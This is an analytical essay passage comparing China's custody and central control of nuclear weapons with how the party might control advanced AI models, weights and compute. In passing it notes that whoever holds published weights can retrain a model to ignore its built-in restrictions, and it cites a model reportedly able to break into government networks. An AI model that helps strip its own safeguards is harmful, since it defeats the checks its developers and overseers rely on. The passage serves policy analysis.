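Custody is central to China's control of its nuclear weapons, but it is the part of the system that would work least well for AI. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Unlike a warhead, weights can also be stolen by copying them, so a guard who checks the store finds nothing missing.

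Some Chinese companies let anyone download their model weights. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) celebrate the release of Kimi K3, which they call the world's largest open-source model by parameter count, at 2.8 trillion. If each parameter takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. It would fit on a large portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in just over six hours, whereas moving one of China's roughly 620 warheads takes a convoy.

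The leadership can return a warhead to its depot when a crisis ends, but it cannot recall a model once the weights are published, since others will have copies. Built-in restrictions are not much help either, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to ignore them.

If the party puts political control first, its leaders should want custody of any technology that could threaten them, even when custody has serious drawbacks, whereas under the strategic explanation they would insist on it only when the drawbacks are small. Storing warheads apart from missiles had few drawbacks for a country that did not plan to fire quickly. Locking up AI models would lose China foreign users and prestige and slow adoption by its own industry. So far leaders have let companies publish their models, which fits the strategic explanation, but they may not regard today's published models as dangerous.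 RAND finds that official discussion in Beijing concentrates on economic uses, with less concern than in Washington about a race to build a machine that matches human ability. A Chinese model that could break into government networks as well as Mythos reportedly can would be a better test of what the leadership will allow.

If leaders did decide to keep such a model secret, they would be protecting something more like a bomb design than a bomb, because both the model and the design are information that a thief can copy. But someone who stole a bomb design would still need plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory, while model weights can be used with only computers.

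Computing power is therefore a better counterpart to nuclear material, and in some ways a good one. Advanced AI chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are difficult to hide. Chips are also scarce in China. RAND says American-led export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and the US Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on renting better chips in overseas data centres.

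The nuclear comparison works well for training a leading model, which takes a very large number of chips for a long time, but much less well for running one. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter about 20 of them could hold all of Kimi K3, and three ordinary eight-chip servers would have some memory left over to run it. A government that counted every large data centre could still miss three servers in an office. Control of computing power can limit who makes the most powerful models and how many copies run at once, but it cannot control a single copy of a model that already exists.

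Unlike plutonium, chips also have ordinary uses. The same data centre can train a weapon system and recommend videos, so an inspector who finds it learns little about what it is used for. Washington has caused much of the scarcity. The party doesn't control the supply of Nvidia chips, and Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own industry. If China succeeds, chips will become more plentiful and harder to count, although Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

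Keeping track of the ingredients is the kind of control that fits AI best. It is also what the party's nuclear system did worst, if Hecker's judgement of its materials accounting in 1994 was right.

### Who would be safer, and from whom

Kania makes a safety argument for central control of nuclear weapons, writing that putting the navy's and air force's weapons directly under the CMC, as the missile force already is, could help reduce the possibility of an accident. For AI, the argument would be that fewer people could start something dangerous and that everyone would know whom to ask. Mediapart's article provides a political version, arguing that the party need not fear the kind of rebellion from its own AI companies that the United States faced from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the Pentagon free access to his company's model, at the risk of losing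 a $200 million contract.

Controlling advanced AI as the party controls nuclear weapons would make unauthorised use by a company less likely, but it would also remove people who might refuse an order. Whether that is safer depends on whether the person giving the orders is wiser than the person who might refuse them. This kind of control also requires the party centre to keep the technology to itself, which it can't do for models that companies have already published.

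Lim's account of the PLA suggests that central control can itself be dangerous. He thinks Xi may regard the CMC as increasingly ceremonial, because the chairman responsibility system now channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff. AI could concentrate that authority further. An order to arm a missile currently needs the help of staff officers, custodians and transport units, any of whom might refuse or report it. If software did more of the planning, checking and communicating, a rebellious general would have fewer people to recruit, but there would also be fewer people who might object to the chairman's orders. No court or legislature in China could take their place. The danger would outlast Xi, because the next chairman would inherit the same power, and a bad succession could leave two men claiming it.

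Lim argues that Xi will rely on AI systems fed with false reports and will be less well informed than he believes, not that AI will give him decisive power. Both could happen, and the combination would be worse than either alone, because a leader with fewer people to restrain him would also be more likely to be wrong.

The most basic objection is to the comparison itself. War on the Rocks argues that AI is poorly suited to arms control because it is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments unwilling to reveal what they have. The commentary in Ta Nea accepts that the nuclear analogy has some basis but says counting algorithms is different from counting missiles and warheads. It adds that the path from peaceful nuclear energy to weapons is clear and international inspectors have long experience monitoring it, whereas a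 single AI model can serve both civilian and military purposes.

This objection is convincing for the commercial industry, where nearly every nuclear control mechanism fails because there is no scarce object to guard, but less so for the PLA's own systems. A program that sorts warning data for the Rocket Force is neither public nor general-purpose, and the CMC can decide who runs it, who may change it and whether a launch order can pass through it. The party may well carry its nuclear habits over to such systems, including its preference for keeping the final decision with one man.

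The clearest sign that leaders had begun to treat models themselves like warheads would be an order to a leading company not to publish its newest weights. The order might be secret, but outsiders would easily notice that the company had not released them.
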